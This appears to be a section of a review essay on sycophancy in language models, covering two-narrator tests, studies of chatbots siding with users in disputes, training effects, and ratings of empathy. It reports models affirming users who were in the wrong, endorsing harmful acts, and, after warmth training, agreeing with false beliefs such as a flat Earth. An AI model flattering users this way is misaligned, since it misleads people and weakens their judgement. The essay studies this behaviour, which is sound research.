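ChatGPT cleared both sides more than twice as often on its website as through the API. This may be because companies give their public chatbots extra instructions to be friendly, though the study couldn't establish the cause. The difference affects much of the literature, since 96% of the 113 sycophancy studies in a review cited by Klem and Peters mainly used APIs. DeepSeek, by contrast, was more consistent on its website than through its API, which was the least consistent of all. Klem and Peters suggest that the value Chinese culture places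 on social harmony may partly explain the website's consistency, but the same company also provides the API.

A model can clear both parties to a dispute without echoing either of them. In one of the disputes, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, she goes out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The teenager's version lacks that excuse, so the two accounts differ in more than who is speaking. A lenient model might also rate neither party's behavior as terrible, and with only two verdicts available it would have to clear them both.

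A third version, told by a neighbour with no stake in the dispute, would help show whether the model favours the user or is just lenient. If the model told the neighbour that the mother was at fault but cleared the mother when she asked, it would be favouring the user. If it told the neighbour that nobody was at fault, it would just be lenient. Klem and Peters also mention earlier research in which models' agreement with a claim depended on whether the prompt said "I believe" or "They believe", which suggests the comparison is worth making.

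### Taking the user's side

Other studies compare models' verdicts with people's without changing the narrator. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, posts from the same forum by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong 42% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable, while a human commenter pointed out that the park had no bins because visitors were expected to take their rubbish home.

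The researchers also compared models' and people's answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice. Models offered emotional validation in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% for people. Models accepted the user's framing of the problem 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people. The second difference is more relevant here because a model can comfort someone and still judge their situation well, but not if it accepts a mistaken premise.

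Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, extended this work to 11 models and studied the effects on users. The models affirmed the poster's behavior in 51% of the forum posts where readers had condemned it. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

In three experiments, 2,405 Americans either imagined themselves in a conflict or discussed one from their own past with a chatbot. Some received replies that took their side, and others received replies that disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how the first group's average ratings differed from the second's.

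| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose side the model had taken. Replies that took the user's side also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, as one would expect if the model were only repeating the user's account.

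The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show how much the supportive replies raised people's confidence and how much the disapproving ones lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral group hard to create. Some people in the live chats who became surer that they were right may have been right, but the model took their side whatever they had done, so its support gave them no reason to be surer.

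### How training can reward an echo

Training a model on people's approval could teach it to echo them, even if nobody intended that. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each rate a chatbot's replies, and each gives higher marks to replies that take their side. The model can please both by learning to agree with whoever is writing, while always siding with landlords or always siding with tenants would please only one of them.

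Some evidence supports this explanation. In their 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues found that the datasets of preferred replies developers use in training implicitly reward sycophancy. In their 2026 experiments, people rated sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to consult the same source again. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

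However, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that sycophancy mostly develops before preference training. They studied three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows each model's score for social sycophancy, which averages measures such as validating the user and accepting the user's framing.

| Model | After learning to predict text | After learning from example conversations | After training on preferences |
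|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

The large increase came during training on example conversations. Across this and two other tests of sycophancy, training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The result weakens the usual explanation but doesn't exclude it. Many of the example conversations were written by larger commercial models that had themselves been trained on preferences, so the small models may have learned approval-seeking behavior from those examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but couldn't test it because the companies don't publish their training data. They also found that the preferred replies in all three preference datasets were, on average, more sycophantic by their internal measure than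 the rejected ones. Training for approval could therefore reward echoing, even though these three models had mostly learned it already.

### Training models to be warmer

The experiments on Claude's internal workings showed that steering it towards a "loving" tone made it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher produced a similar effect through ordinary training in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. According to the paper's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings but keep every factual detail. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on the rewritten replies.

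The tests asked about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so the right answers didn't depend on anyone's feelings. The researchers also added statements of the user's mood, a wrong belief, or both to the questions. In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model answers that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

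| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions was 7.4.

The increase doesn't seem to come from a general loss of ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. Further training alone doesn't seem to explain the increase either. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. This control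 isn't perfect, because the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

A user's sadness is irrelevant to a question about the shape of the Earth. A warm model that makes more mistakes when the user is sad must have detected the sadness but responded to it badly. Recognising an emotion and responding well to it are therefore separate abilities, as GPT-5's results in the study by Lv and colleagues also suggested. The experiment is less informative about personal advice, where feelings matter and there is often no agreed answer. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that the warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving such advice.

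In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the chatbot's reply took their side. The reply's tone made no significant difference to either. Telling a chatbot to sound more neutral would therefore probably not help if it still sided with the user.

### What ratings of empathy measure

People often rate messages from language models as more empathic than messages from other people. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people in one experiment and 500 in another to rate relationship advice. Participants rated the model-written advice higher for overall quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy (roughly, the wish to help). The University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* describes four experiments in which people found ChatGPT's replies more compassionate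 than those of trained crisis workers.

People don't necessarily choose what they rate highly. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, at Penn State and the University of Toronto, ran four studies in which people chose whether to receive an empathic response from a person or from ChatGPT. Participants chose the person 57–62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website. Yet those who chose the AI rated its replies as better, more effortful and more effective at making them feel heard. People who choose a chatbot may already like chatbots more, which could account for some of the difference.

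People who rated ChatGPT's effort can only have been describing how the text reads, because ChatGPT doesn't try harder for one user than for another. Ratings of understanding could have the same basis. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people rate a message as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it, so ratings don't depend on the text alone.

A high rating doesn't show whether a model inferred a user's feelings or echoed them, because either can earn a high rating. Suppose Ana says she is relieved to have lost a prize. A reply that explained why would please her, but a reply that only repeated her relief in warmer words might please her too. She already knows about her father's illness and the year abroad that came with the prize, so she can fill in the reasons herself. Users may even rate echoing higher when they are in the wrong, since participants in Cheng and colleagues'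 experiments preferred replies that took their side.

Some evidence suggests that people value guidance as well as validation. In five studies with 1,233 participants, researchers at Manchester and Durham compared emotional support messages written by people with messages written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models matched people and sometimes did better (Durham University, *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support*, 2026; University of Manchester, *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support and sometimes better*). How well the models did depended on the emotional context. Specific, actionable guidance was a key ingredient and could improve messages from both people and models.

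An echo contains no guidance, so this finding counts against the idea that models get high ratings only by repeating people's feelings back to them. But it doesn't show that models infer anything about the person, because they can also produce guidance by following a pattern. Advice to talk to someone you trust and get some sleep is actionable and suits nearly everybody. Researchers could check by swapping replies between people who feel the same emotion for different reasons. If Ana's friend is also relieved, but because a medical test came back clear, advice written for Ana should be of little use to the friend. If the friend rates it as highly as Ana does, Ana's rating didn't depend on how well the advice fitted her circumstances.

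### Models as judges of empathy

Independent judges might be a better guide than users' ratings. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and three language models judged 200 real conversations in which one person described a personal problem and the other offered support. The judges used four frameworks from psychology, communication research and language processing. The models judged almost as well as the experts and much better than the crowdworkers, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026).

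A model that judges empathy in a conversation between two other people has no user to please. Its success is therefore good evidence that it can recognise empathic communication, but poor evidence of how it behaves when somebody confides in it. The success may also depend on what the model has to recognise. A reply's wording shows whether it contains encouragement, but whether that encouragement suits the person depends on their situation.

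GPT-4o's record as a judge of sycophancy is mixed. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that it agreed with the majority of three human annotators more than 83% of the time on every measure. But when Klem and Peters had two people check 100 replies, GPT-4o classified 53% of them as accepting the user's framing, while the two people classified 31% and 36% that way. Cheng's annotators knew the project and had discussed their disagreements after a trial round, which may have brought their standards closer to the instructions GPT-4o received. The two-narrator test doesn't need a judge of sycophancy, because researchers only compare the tested model's two verdicts.

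A useful experiment would combine the two roles by taking a model that had cleared both landlord and tenant, showing it its own replies as if another chatbot had written them, and asking whether they were fair. If the model saw the contradiction, it would have the right standard but have failed to apply it to its own users. GPT-4o similarly failed to use what it knew about Mary and the mouldy crisps.

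### When acknowledging a feeling is right

Acknowledging a feeling is often part of good support, and sometimes most of it. Klem and Peters accept that validation and softened criticism can be appropriate empathy or politeness, so their test may count some appropriate responses as sycophancy. A test that penalised all sympathy would give a model its best scores simply for being cold.

The tenant who knocked a hole in the wall might get one of three replies. The first says that losing $900 just before a move must be a blow, but that the landlord may charge her for the repair. The second says that it must be a blow and that the landlord is taking advantage of her. The third says only that she has to pay. The first two acknowledge her feelings equally well, but the second takes her side instead of judging the facts. A fair test would therefore score sympathy and judgement separately, and count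 a reply as an echo only if its judgement matches the user's feelings when the facts support the opposite conclusion.

Klem and Peters' figures suggest that a model's rate of validation doesn't determine its rate of one-sided verdicts. ChatGPT-5.3 validated the user in about 96% of its open-ended replies both through the API and on the website, yet it cleared both parties more than twice as often on the website. The two measures used different posts, however. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. Whether that would preserve both warmth and honesty is an open question.

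A user's feelings can also be relevant facts. If the landlord keeps letting himself into the flat and the tenant is frightened, her fear is one reason he should give notice. A model that weighed her fear would be applying the norm, and it should give that fear the same weight when the landlord is the one asking. A tenant who writes only that she misses her old flat hasn't asked who was right about the deposit. A reply that acknowledged her sadness without mentioning the dispute would be better than a verdict.
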